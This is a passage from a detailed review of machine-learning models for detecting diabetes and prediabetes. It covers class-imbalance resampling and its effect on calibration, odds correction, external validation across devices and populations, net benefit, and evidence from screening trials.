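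Aich and colleagues recommend CopulaSMOTE for screening that prioritises sensitivity, and they acknowledge that its benefits depend on the algorithm and the measure. But they did not test the simplest alternative, which is to train on the original data and flag people using a risk threshold below 50%. They also did not compare CopulaSMOTE with class weights or check whether the predicted risks were accurate. The study therefore cannot show that artificial patients are needed to reach a sensitivity of 77%.

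### Where the argument against resampling began

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested a lower cut-off using ovarian cancer data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour. Their models used age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour. They fitted two kinds of logistic regression to the original training data and to versions resampled by random undersampling, random oversampling (which duplicates real cases) or SMOTE. They then tested all the models on 674 women who were not in the training data.

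The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. Resampling raised sensitivity from about 30% to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. Training on the original data gave results in the same ranges when the cut-off for flagging women was a predicted risk of 19.2%, the proportion of cancers in the training set. Resampling therefore had no advantage over changing the cut-off.

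Resampling also made the predicted risks too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to the logarithm of each predicted odds to make the risks correct on average. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. A perfect intercept is 0, and a negative one means that the predicted risks are too high. The intercept was about 0.06 for the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling, so the resampled models overstated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold. A surgeon who used them to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have sent far too many women to a specialist centre.

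In 24 simulated scenarios, each repeated 2,000 times, resampling did not systematically improve the AUC. It made the models overestimate risk, and the overestimation grew as the condition became rarer. The median calibration intercept, which is negative when predicted risks are too high on average, was −0.7 or lower when 30% of people had the condition, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. Undersampling caused another problem at 1% because it cut a training set of 2,500 people to about 50, sometimes with 24 predictors.

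These results covered only logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the work to more flexible methods, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost. They simulated 18 scenarios and trained 30 combinations of algorithm and correction in each. Models without a correction were always at least as well calibrated as those with one. Adjusting the intercept afterwards did not always fix the miscalibration.

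The two studies share authors, and both rely heavily on simulated data, which may be tidier than real patients' records. Their findings needed testing on real data by another team.

### Ten clinical datasets

Andersen and colleagues published such a test in July 2026. They retrained existing models and trained new ones on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class balance of the training data. Seven of the datasets concern diabetes, prediabetes or glucose, including Pima, two sets of CGM recordings from people with type 1 diabetes, and the telephone survey that Aich and colleagues used. The others concern sepsis, coronary artery disease and deaths in intensive care. The models included logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost, neural networks and TabPFN, a large model pretrained for tabular data. They compared no resampling with random oversampling, random undersampling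 and SMOTE, each of which made the classes equal in size.

Across all models, the median AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The fall with undersampling could be due to chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which means the predictions got worse.

The table shows four of the diabetes tasks with random oversampling. The last column gives the calculated change in the intercept when the classes are made equal, −ln((1 − π) / π), where π is the original share of positive records.

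| Task and model | Share positive | AUC before and after | Intercept before and after | Change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 0.83, 0.83 | −0.20, −3.27 | −3.07 | −3.18 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 0.83, 0.82 | −0.09, −1.71 | −1.62 | −1.82 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes, logistic regression | 21.6% | 0.76, 0.75 | −0.09, −1.32 | −1.23 | −1.29 |
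| Pima, logistic regression | 34.9% | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.03, −0.61 | −0.64 | −0.62 |

The observed changes are close to the predicted ones. In these models, oversampling did little except shift the predicted risks to what they would be if half of all people had the condition. For undiagnosed diabetes, the Brier score worsened from 0.027 to 0.162. Giving everyone a risk of 4% would have scored 0.038, so the oversampled model's risks were much less accurate than that constant estimate, although it still ranked people as well as before.

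SMOTE sometimes worsened the ranking too. It lowered the AUC for undiagnosed diabetes from 0.84 to 0.73 when used with AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines many models. Only one result clearly favoured resampling. In a random forest that predicted low glucose in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text reports that oversampling and undersampling lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.1, but the individual results imply a drop of about 0.01, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The scores for weekly low glucose in type 1 diabetes also do not fit the stated prevalence of 9.6%. Always predicting 9.6% would give a Brier score of 0.087, where lower is better, yet the apparently well-calibrated XGBoost model scored 0.138. Neither problem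 affects the four tasks in the table. The team tested resampling only to equal class sizes, and a milder correction would distort the predicted risks less.

### Evidence that resampling sometimes helps

The case against resampling is strongest for modern algorithms and for predicted risks. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. The benchmark did not include strong ensemble methods, class weights or adjusted cut-offs.

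Their own benchmark tested six algorithms on 106 datasets. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the 636 combinations when they scored models by the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which rewards a balance between the two. When they used AUC, SMOTE won in 49.7%. With random forests and gradient boosting, adjusting the cut-off worked better than SMOTE even on the first measure, and class weights did about equally well.

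They also searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine of the 14 studies found that calibration was worse after oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Oversampling therefore often distorts predicted risks, but not always, perhaps because some of the datasets were only mildly imbalanced.

### Correcting the odds

When the distortion comes only from the changed class balance, a simple formula can undo it. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds of having diabetes are the odds in the population multiplied by a factor that reflects that person's measurements. Balanced training data set the population odds to 1, so the model's output contains only the second factor. To get the real odds, multiply by those in the population:

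real odds = model's odds × π / (1 − π)

At 10% prevalence, π / (1 − π) is 1/9. Multiplying the predicted odds by 1/9 lowers a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) to 10% (odds of 1/9), and a predicted risk of 80% (odds of 4) to about 31% (odds of 4/9).

| Risk from the balanced model | Real risk at 10% prevalence | Real risk at 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 80% | 31% | 11% |
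| 90% | 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 68% | 37% |

A watch that displayed "80% risk of diabetes" without this correction could frighten a user whose real risk was 11%. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how people are ranked, and therefore doesn't change the AUC.

*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a correction. In simulations and data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

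The formula suits random oversampling and undersampling, which leave the typical values within each class unchanged. It is less reliable after SMOTE, whose artificial records can differ from real ones, or with a flexible model that has memorised duplicated cases. In the undiagnosed diabetes data, random oversampling changed AutoGluon's intercept by −1.56, about half the predicted amount, so applying the formula would have made its risk estimates too low.

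### Thresholds, class weights and recalibration

Changing the threshold is enough when the predicted risks are sound and someone needs a yes-or-no answer. It requires no retraining and leaves the predicted risks unchanged. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found. For a threshold of t, the limit is (1 − t) / t false alarms per case found. A threshold of 5% may be sensible if a false alarm leads only to a cheap blood test, but it should be much higher if a false alarm leads to surgery.

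Researchers who balance the classes and keep the 50% cut-off are also setting a risk threshold, though they may not realise it. At 10% prevalence, this corresponds to flagging everyone whose real risk is above 10%. The threshold falls to 3% when prevalence is 3%, which means accepting up to 32 false alarms per case. The trade-off then depends on the share of cases in the data, which has no connection with the harm of a missed diagnosis. Researchers who pick a threshold from the data should do so without using the test set.

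Class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more, are useful when an algorithm would otherwise learn almost nothing about that class, or when there are more than two classes and a single threshold can't determine the prediction. Mujahid and Penkova used them for their three groups, partly because SMOTE could create combinations of traits that no real participant has. Weights keep every real record and add no artificial ones, so they are usually preferable to SMOTE for classification alone.

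Class weights also distort the predicted risks. Giving each case ten times the weight has much the same effect as including it ten times, so the odds need the same correction. Andersen and colleagues' model for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes may be an unintended example. Before any resampling, its intercept was −3.30, close to what equal classes would produce when about 3% of patients die. The original model may already have used class weights, though the paper does not say so.

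Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted risks using data with realistic class proportions. The simplest version changes only the model's intercept. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this brought the median calibration intercepts of almost all resampled models to between −0.07 and 0.03. A fuller version also changes the slope, which corrects risks that are too extreme or too close to the average. Recalibration is enough when a model ranks people well but its risks are too high or too low. It cannot improve a poor ranking, so resampling and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if resampling improved the AUC.

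Of the 110 applied studies that Intharah and colleagues read, only nine compared resampling with class weights or an adjusted threshold, and only two checked calibration.

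## Performance in people from elsewhere

Changing the cut-off or correcting the odds can adapt a model to a population where diabetes is rarer, but people elsewhere may also be older, take different drugs or wear a different sensor. External validation means testing a finished model, without retraining it, on people from a different place, time or study.

*Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition strictly. The people in the test must be people whose data were not used to build the model, choose its features, tune its settings or test it internally. A random split, cross-validation and a held-out part of the same dataset all count as internal validation, even if the researchers split the data by person.

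### New people, dates, places and devices

The easiest test uses new people from the same study. They joined in the same way, wore the same device and had the same blood test, so a good score mainly shows that the model has not just memorised individuals. *SweetDeep* included people from several countries, but its 82.5% accuracy comes from cross-validation on all of them together, which is an internal test.

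People from a later period are a somewhat harder test, because phones, treatments and the kinds of people who volunteer change over time. Testing in another hospital or country adds differences in population, laboratory methods and medical care. A different device changes the signal itself, so a model can fail even on patients from the clinic where it was developed.

Several of these usually change at once, so it is hard to tell why a score fell. Recording the same people with two devices would isolate the effect of the device. *Assessment of Blood Glucose Measurement Using New Noninvasive Technology* describes a study that collected such data from 885 people, with eight pulse recordings per person across four mealtimes and two wearables.

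### Effects on ranking and on predicted risks

In a new population, a model may rank people by risk less accurately, which lowers its AUC, or its predicted risks may stop matching how often people have diabetes. Some changes in population cause only one of these problems.

| What changes | Ranking (AUC) | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes is rarer, but people with and without it are otherwise the same | Unchanged | Too high |
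| Everyone is of a similar age | Lower | Can stay correct |
| More patients take drugs that alter the signal | Higher or lower | Often wrong |
| More people have darker skin, which can weaken an optical pulse signal | Often lower | Often wrong for the people affected |
| A new sensor adds the same amount to every reading | Unchanged in a simple linear model | Too high or too low |
| A new sensor or a firmware update makes the signal noisier | Lower | Too extreme |
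| A different test defines diabetes | Higher or lower | Wrong if the test counts more or fewer people |

If only prevalence differs, the AUC stays the same, and correcting the odds for the new prevalence is enough to fix the predicted risks. For a model from a town where 12% of people have diabetes, used in a similar town where 6% do, the correction lowers a predicted risk of 30% to about 17%.

The range of ages in a group can change a model's AUC even when its predicted risks stay correct. Suppose a model uses only age and gives the correct risk at every age. In a clinic where every patient is 60, its risks would still be correct, but its AUC would be 0.5 because everyone would get the same score.

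*Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) tests large models trained on data from wearables. One task was to recognise people who take calcium-channel blockers, a type of blood pressure drug. The pulse model's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.73 within each of three age groups, but 0.84 among 348 American Indian participants of all ages. Mixing ages probably explains much of the difference, since older people take these drugs far more often.

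Reported accuracy also depends on how a study defines the condition. Koga, Kaneda and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence identifies individuals with prediabetes using single-lead electrocardiograms*, built an ECG model called DiaCardia to recognise people with either prediabetes or diabetes. The model's AUC rose as they made the blood test cut-offs for a positive case stricter, reaching 0.883 at the thresholds for diabetes, compared with 0.851 for their main definition. A model can therefore look worse when milder cases count as positive, even if the sensor and the people are the same.

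### How reviewers judge prediction studies

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) reviewed machine learning across medicine in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* and found that external tests were already uncommon. In a random sample of articles from 2018 and 2019, they found 152 eligible studies, of which 19 had tested their own model externally. They assessed them with PROBAST, a set of questions about a study's participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. A high risk of bias means that flaws in the study could have distorted the reported performance, but it does not prove the result wrong.

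The reviewers assessed the 152 models and the 19 external tests separately and judged 148 of the 171 analyses (87%) to be at high risk of bias. More than half of the models had fewer than ten people with the outcome for each candidate input. Eight of the 19 external tests had fewer than 100 people with the outcome. The review excluded studies that used machine learning to analyze images or signals, so it provides little direct evidence about wearables.

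Two newer tools deal with machine learning in more detail. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist that Gibson and colleagues applied to the Kaggle tables, appeared in 2024. Authors who follow it explain how their test data differ from the data used to build the model, and report performance in important subgroups. PROBAST+AI followed in 2025 and helps readers judge whether a study's methods are sound. It has separate questions about building a model and testing one.

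Wang and colleagues used the original PROBAST for their review and added six checks based on PROBAST+AI:

1. Did the researchers keep training, validation and test data apart?
2. Did they fill in missing values, scale the data and choose features using only training data?
3. Did they balance the classes only within the training data?
4. Did they tune and choose the model without using the final test data?
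5. If they used cross-validation for tuning, did they nest it or separate the steps in an equivalent way?
6. Could repeated model selection, or preparing the full dataset at once, have leaked information?

A study can pass all six checks even if its model fails on people from elsewhere, because none of the checks requires an external test. Wang and colleagues judged 14 of their 26 studies to be at low risk of bias, but at least 13 of those had no external test.

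### One external test among 110 models

The review by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers 26 studies with 435,647 participants. Twenty-three try to recognise existing prediabetes, and three forecast problems with glucose. Most of the models use check-up data or questionnaires instead of sensor signals, though they include the ECG model IGRNet. Researchers had tested 109 of the 110 models only internally.

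The internal AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.9989. The lowest came from a random forest in a diet study of 823 young Korean adults. The highest came from an Egyptian study that classified 260 people as healthy, prediabetic or diabetic, so it is not an AUC for prediabetes alone. The model's inputs included fasting glucose and HbA1c, which leaked the target because the participants' glucose status had helped define the groups. A version that used only molecular markers still reached 0.9956, so this leakage does not fully explain the high AUC.

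The median of the studies' best internal AUCs was about 0.82. It fell only to 0.81 when Wang and colleagues excluded studies whose inputs clearly overlapped with the label, and to 0.80 when they instead excluded the 12 studies (46%) at high risk of bias. The flaws they could identify therefore explain little of the typical internal score. The 46% is lower than the 87% from the 2021 review, but this does not prove that research has improved, because the two reviews cover different topics and different reviewers judged the risk of bias.

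Few of the 26 studies examined calibration or compared subgroups. Wang and colleagues suggest testing a model in at least three independent populations before routine use, as a practical benchmark rather than a fixed requirement.

Only one model in the review had an external test, and its AUC fell from 0.746 internally to 0.590 and 0.523 in two outside groups. DiaCardia also had an external test, but the review doesn't list it, perhaps because DiaCardia's label combines prediabetes with diabetes.

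### Retinal photographs from three countries

The externally tested model in the review uses photographs of the back of the eye, where damage to small blood vessels can be visible, rather than data from a wearable sensor. Pushpanathan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Vision transformer-based stratification of pre/diabetic and pre/hypertensive patients from retinal photographs*, trained neural networks on photographs from 61,598 people in UK Biobank and 9,413 in a Singapore study, holding back 15% of the pooled data for the internal test. They ran the external tests on data from another Singapore study, with 3,999 people, and one from Beijing, with 3,146. The table gives the AUCs.

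| Task | Internal test | Singapore | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediabetes or healthy | 0.746 | 0.590 | 0.523 |
| Diabetes or not | 0.820 | 0.755 | 0.635 |
| Hypertension or not | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.727 |

For prediabetes in Beijing, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.488 to 0.557, so the model may have been no better than guessing.

The internal score for prediabetes was probably too high. In the training data, 41% of the Singapore participants had prediabetes, compared with 12.5% of the British participants, and the two studies used different cameras. A model that could only identify which study a photograph came from would have an AUC of about 0.64. A model that could also rank people within each study with an AUC of 0.66 would have an overall AUC of about 0.746. Part of the fall to 0.590 may therefore have occurred because the model could no longer use differences between the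 two pooled studies.

The other two tasks fit this explanation. Diabetes was also much more common in the Singapore training data than in the British data (29% against 5%), and the AUC for predicting it fell in both external tests. Hypertension was about equally common in the two (63% and 56%), so recognising which study a person came from would hardly have helped the model predict it, and the AUC rose in the external Singapore group.

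The labels also differed, because the two training studies could identify prediabetes only from HbA1c, while the external studies also had fasting glucose. The Beijing values look inconsistent. The average HbA1c of 4.6% corresponds to an average glucose of about 4.7 mmol/L, yet average fasting glucose was 5.7 mmol/L, and fasting glucose is normally lower than the whole-day average. Some of the model's apparent errors in Beijing could therefore come from the blood tests.

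This case shows that an internal AUC of about 0.75 can fall almost to chance in people from elsewhere. The usual size of the fall can't be estimated from it, because it involves only one model, which used one kind of image to detect prediabetes, and prediabetes is harder to detect than diabetes.

### ECG and pulse models in outside groups

Performance fell much less for three models that use heart or pulse signals. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes AIRE-DM, the ECG model that gained only a little when combined with a risk questionnaire. Koga and colleagues tested DiaCardia at a second clinic. *A digital biomarker of diabetes from smartphone-based vascular signals* (Avram, Olgin and colleagues, 2020) describes the third model, which uses pulse recordings made by placing a finger on a phone's camera.

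| Model | People or records used to build and test it | Internal AUC | External group | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRE-DM | 189,537 hospital patients in Boston | 0.724 | 65,606 people in UK Biobank | 0.735 |
| AIRE-DM | Same | 0.724 | 13,739 public servants in Brazil | 0.706 |
| DiaCardia | 16,766 check-up records in Tokyo | 0.851 | 2,456 people at another Tokyo clinic | 0.785 |
| Phone pulse, all recordings averaged | 53,870 app users | 0.766 | 7,806 later app users | 0.740 |
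| Phone pulse, single recordings | Same | 0.680 | 181 patients at three heart clinics | 0.682 |

AIRE-DM had the most demanding test. The share of people with diabetes was 12% in Boston, 6% in UK Biobank and 20% in Brazil, and the average age ranged from 52 to 65. The Boston diabetes labels came from hospital diagnosis codes, while the Brazilian labels also used blood tests, which detect undiagnosed cases. The AUC was similar in all three groups, but only moderate. For forecasting new cases, the C-index, an equivalent of the AUC for events over time, was 0.667 in Boston, 0.688 in UK Biobank and 0.625 in Brazil.

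The evidence on AIRE-DM's calibration is weaker. The paper calls the forecasts well calibrated and reports a Brier score of 0.145 for UK Biobank, where 0.6% of participants developed diabetes during follow-up. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 0.6% risk for everyone would score about 0.006. The researchers may have calculated the score for a much longer period, but as reported, it does not support their claim.

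DiaCardia's second clinic used an ECG machine from another manufacturer. Sensitivity fell from 86% to 78% and specificity from 70% to 66%, a moderate loss. But both clinics examine people in Tokyo who come for check-ups, so the test covers a change of clinic and device more than a change of population. Koga and colleagues also built a version for the single lead that a watch can record. Its AUC was 0.844, but it was tested only internally, on signals from a clinical machine.

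The researchers also tried to rule out age and other confounders by retraining DiaCardia on groups matched for age, sex, BMI, smoking, alcohol and hypertension. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.789, but they appear to have tested it on the original, unmatched test set. Across the full dataset, people with raised glucose were about 12 years older than the others, so age could still account for part of that AUC.

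In the phone study, the model ranked later app users almost as well as before, but its cut-off no longer worked as intended. The AUC fell only from 0.766 to 0.740. At the same cut-off, sensitivity rose from 75% to 81%, but the model also flagged 46% of people without diabetes, up from 35%. Scores had evidently drifted upwards. Newer phones or a different mix of users could have caused this, and the study does not separate the two.

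The heart clinic patients made only one recording each, so their results should be compared with those for single recordings in the internal test, where the AUC was nearly the same. Positive predictive value was much higher in the clinics than in the internal test (32% against 10%), mainly because 21% of the clinic patients had diabetes. The model found 16 of the 21 patients who learned at the clinic that they had diabetes, but it also flagged 47% of the people without diabetes. The AUC for these new cases was 0.644 (interval 0.546 to 0.744).

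The app users had reported their own diagnoses. Avram and colleagues compared such reports with blood tests in 12,073 participants. Of the 9,853 who said they did not have diabetes, 1,086 (11%) had it according to the tests. This suggests that many of the "healthy" labels were wrong, although people who have had a blood test may not be typical.

### From a webcam to a smartphone

A change of device can make a model useless even within one hospital. In *Camera-based HbA1c estimation using remote photoplethysmography*, Abdullah, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimated HbA1c from video of the face, which changes colour slightly with each pulse. Their model also used age, sex, height, weight, BMI and skin tone. They trained it on 53 people at Singapore General Hospital recorded with a laptop webcam, and tested it on 106 others recorded with smartphones.

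The model's average error on the 106 new people was 1.48 percentage points of HbA1c. Always predicting the average of the webcam group gave an error of 1.31, and a model without the camera signal gave 1.21. Nervotec, which developed the software, had already deployed an earlier model on its platform. That model's developers had split the recording windows at random, and its error on the 106 new people was also 1.48.

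A simple classifier could tell webcam recordings from smartphone recordings perfectly. The recordings differed partly because the phone app rounded the average colour of each part of the face to a whole number, although the pulse usually changes that colour by less than one unit. Device tests therefore need to cover the app and firmware versions as well as the camera or sensor.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of device, but the small training set may also have contributed. When they retrained the model on data from both devices, the error fell from 1.45 with 25 people to 1.10 with 190, and on average the model beat all the baselines only when trained on at least 100 people. In another experiment, they trained it on 148 people from the webcam group and an earlier smartphone group, and its error on the same 106 people was 1.19, slightly better than the best baseline's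 1.27. That training set was larger and more varied, so the experiment does not show which change helped more.

### Results by sex, ethnicity and skin tone

Few studies report enough detail to show whether a model works equally well for everyone. The AIRE-DM researchers found that adding the ECG to the risk questionnaire improved forecasts in every demographic, ethnic and socioeconomic group they examined. DiaCardia had an internal AUC of 0.814 for men and 0.843 for women. Both are lower than the overall 0.851, probably partly because recognising a person's sex helps in a mixed group, where men made up 60% of the people with raised glucose but only 40% of the others. Koga and colleagues also split the training data by sex for this comparison, and the smaller training sets may have lowered both scores.

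A larger error in one group does not necessarily mean that the sensor works less well for that group. Among the 106 smartphone participants, Abdullah and colleagues found an average error of 1.69 for people with darker skin and 1.37 for people with lighter skin. But always predicting the average, without using the camera, gave errors of 1.50 and 1.21. The model was therefore worse than this constant prediction by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.19 and 0.16. It was worse by 0.35 for women and by only 0.03 for men. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant, but with only 36 people in the darker-skinned group, the study could easily have missed a real one.

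## From a correct prediction to a better outcome for patients

A model can rank people correctly in a new country, as AIRE-DM did fairly well, without improving anyone's health. A correct flag helps only if the person doesn't already know about the diabetes, sees the alert, takes a blood test that confirms the diagnosis, receives treatment or support, and benefits from receiving it earlier, none of which accuracy measures.

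### What becomes of 1,040 correct flags

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that reviews the evidence on preventive care, cites estimates that 13% of American adults have diabetes and that 21.4% of those were unaware of it or did not report it. At those rates, 1,300 of every 10,000 adults have diabetes, and about 278 of them are undiagnosed. Suppose all 10,000 wear a watch that detects diabetes with 80% sensitivity. Apart from the two survey estimates, all shares in the table are illustrative assumptions.

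| Step | Share | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes | 13% (survey) | 1,300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80% | 1,040 |
| Did not already know | 21.4% (survey) | 223 |
| Sees the alert and takes it seriously | 80% | 178 |
| Has a confirmatory blood test | 60% | 107 |
| Receives treatment or support | 90% | 96 |
| Is healthier for having it earlier | 10% | 10 |

The watch correctly identifies 1,040 people with diabetes, but this improves the health of only about ten of them. Even these numbers may be too high, because the table is based on the assumption that the watch detects undiagnosed diabetes as well as it detects long-standing, treated diabetes.

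A model with 100% sensitivity would raise the final number from 10 to 12. Persuading 90% of people to have the blood test, instead of 60%, would raise it to 14. Under these assumptions, a developer would improve health more by working on follow-up than on accuracy.

Screening trials give some idea of what share of people would have the blood test. In *Screening for type 2 diabetes and population mortality over 10 years (ADDITION-Cambridge)*, Simmons, Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues (2012) report that 73% of the high-risk people registered with the screening practices attended. In Denmark, doctors' practices sent a risk questionnaire to 153,107 people and invited those at moderate to high risk for a check. According to *Effect of screening for type 2 diabetes on risk of cardiovascular disease*, 27,177 attended, or 18% of those sent the questionnaire. A watch notification could do better or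 worse than either approach. If only 30% of people had the blood test, about five of the 10,000 would benefit.

Fewer people seem to drop out between diagnosis and treatment. *Change in cardiovascular risk factors following early diagnosis of type 2 diabetes* reports that 95% of the 3,233 people whose diabetes was found by screening in three countries agreed to join a treatment trial. The last share in the table, the 10% who benefit from earlier treatment, is the hardest to estimate.

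### False alarms and false reassurance

If the watch has a specificity of 85%, it also flags 1,305 of the 8,700 people without diabetes. That is almost six false alarms for every undiagnosed person it flags. Each false alarm leads to an appointment, a blood test and perhaps some days of worry.

Screening does not appear to cause lasting distress. The USPSTF found no clinically significant differences in anxiety, depression or worry between screened and unscreened groups in the trials it reviewed. Anxiety may have risen at six weeks among people told they had diabetes, compared with people whose screening found none. But those trials offered screening through a doctor's practice, while a watch can raise an alarm at any time and repeat it. If a device wrongly flagged 1% of healthy users each month, and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag 11% of them within a year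 (1 − 0.99¹²). In practice, it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly.

The watch also gives a clear result to about 55 people with undiagnosed diabetes. The reassurance is justified for most users, because among people with no previous diagnosis, the chance of having diabetes is about 3.1% before the result and 0.7% after a clear one. But someone with thirst and weight loss might put off seeing a doctor, and someone due for a routine blood test might skip it. If half of the 55 skip a test they would otherwise have had, about 28 diagnoses are missed, which must be weighed against the 107 the watch makes possible. A message such as "this watch cannot rule out diabetes" might reduce the number of missed diagnoses.

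### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts the cases a model finds and its false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the risk above which a blood test seems worthwhile. A doctor who would test up to 49 healthy people to find one case is using a t of 2%, so net benefit subtracts 1/49 of a found case for each false positive. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t, since doctors and patients will disagree about which t is right.

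Suppose 300 of 10,000 people have undiagnosed diabetes. Testing nobody has a net benefit of zero. If we treat the HbA1c test as the standard, giving it to everyone finds all 300 cases but also tests 9,700 people without diabetes. At a threshold probability (t) of 2%, the net benefit is 300 − 9,700 / 49, or about 102 cases per 10,000 people. A model or questionnaire that selects people for the blood test is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than this.

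The table compares these strategies using the UK Biobank AUCs of AIRE-DM, the risk questionnaire and the two combined. Net benefit can't be calculated from an AUC alone, so the figures are also based on the assumptions that scores follow bell curves of equal width, that the predicted risks are correct, and that the AUCs hold for undiagnosed people.

| Who gets an HbA1c test | t = 1% | t = 2% | t = 5% |
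|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 202 | 102 | −211 |
| People selected by the ECG model | 209 | 145 | 56 |
| People selected by the questionnaire | 213 | 154 | 69 |
| People selected by both together | 219 | 167 | 90 |

The questionnaire beats the ECG model in all three columns, although it needs no sensor. At a t of 2%, adding the ECG to the questionnaire finds two more cases than the questionnaire alone and spares about 560 healthy people a blood test. Whether that justifies recording 10,000 ECGs depends on their cost, which net benefit doesn't include. The cost may be small if people already own a suitable watch, but AIRE-DM's single-lead version was less accurate.

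In the 1% column, where a blood test counts as almost harmless, testing everyone is nearly as good as using any of the models. At 5%, testing everyone is worse than testing nobody.

Net benefit also falls when predicted risks are wrong. At 3% prevalence, a model trained on balanced classes overstates the odds of diabetes about 32-fold. A doctor who tested everyone with a displayed risk above 2% would be testing everyone with a real risk above 0.06%, which is nearly the whole population. The net benefit would fall to about 102 per 10,000 people, the same as testing everyone without a model.

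Net benefit still counts each detected case as a benefit, whether or not detection improves the patient's health. Trials are needed to determine whether earlier detection makes patients healthier.

### Does screening save lives?

The USPSTF found two randomised trials that compared screening for diabetes with no screening. In the larger, ADDITION-Cambridge, Simmons and colleagues assigned 33 general practices in eastern England to one of three groups: 15 screened patients and treated any diabetes intensively, 13 screened and gave routine care, and five did not screen. The 20,184 participants were aged 40 to 69 and at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes according to a questionnaire-style score. Screening began with finger-prick glucose and HbA1c tests and ended, where needed, with a glucose tolerance test.

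After a median of 9.6 years, the death rate in the screening practices was 1.06 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.25). Deaths from cardiovascular disease, cancer or diabetes did not differ significantly either.

This result is weak evidence on whether earlier treatment helps people with diabetes, because only 466 of the 16,047 people in the screening practices (3%) were diagnosed. If these 466 would otherwise have died at twice the usual rate, and treatment prevented a fifth of their deaths, total deaths in the screening practices would fall by about 1%. A trial with an interval from 0.90 to 1.25 could not have detected that. Doctors in the other practices also found some of the diabetes there during those ten years, which narrowed the difference further. The trial is still evidence that a single round of screening does not greatly reduce deaths in the population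 as a whole.

A null result for deaths also does not rule out effects on other outcomes. Diabetes damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, and a patient can lose sight or need dialysis without dying within a decade. The USPSTF reports no significant differences in kidney disease, nerve damage, cardiovascular events or quality of life, but researchers collected these data from only a minority of participants.

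The other trial took place in a single practice in Ely. Researchers randomly chose 1,705 of 4,936 people to invite to screening in 1990–1992 (Simmons, Rahman and colleagues, 2010, *Effect of population screening for type 2 diabetes on mortality*). The USPSTF counts the trial as showing no reduction in deaths, while *Screening for type 2 diabetes* describes a reduction up to 1999 that later disappeared. Screening brought the diagnosis forward by an estimated 3.3 years.

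### Comparisons that flatter screening

ADDITION-Cambridge also shows how easily a study without randomisation could make a watch appear to save lives. MDedge's *Mass diabetes screening doesn't change death rates* reports that people who attended screening were 17% less likely to die than people in practices that did not screen, while those who refused screening were 62% more likely to die. Neither the people who refused nor those in the comparison practices were screened, so screening cannot explain the difference between them. The people who refused were often younger, obese men who were less likely to take blood pressure drugs, so they differed from those who attended before the trial began. A company that compared users who act on its alerts with users who ignore them would probably see a similar gap, even if the alerts were useless.

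In Denmark, researchers compared people diagnosed with diabetes in practices that took part in screening with people diagnosed in all other practices. *The Legacy Effect in the Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* reports a 21% lower death rate and 16% fewer cardiovascular events in the screening group. But the practices were not assigned at random, and screening found only 1,533 (11%) of the 13,992 people diagnosed in the screening group. If those 1,533 would otherwise have died at the same rate as the rest, preventing all their deaths would account for only about half of the 21% reduction. Something else must have contributed, perhaps differences between the practices or the heart checks that came with the screening. *Screening for type 2 diabetes* reports no effect on deaths across the whole invited population, including everyone without diabetes.

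Earlier diagnosis also makes patients appear to survive longer even when it doesn't delay death, which is called lead-time bias. If a man would die at 75 either way, diagnosing him at 60 instead of 63 adds three years to his measured survival with diabetes. Trials avoid this by measuring survival from the day of random assignment.

### Treating diabetes found by screening

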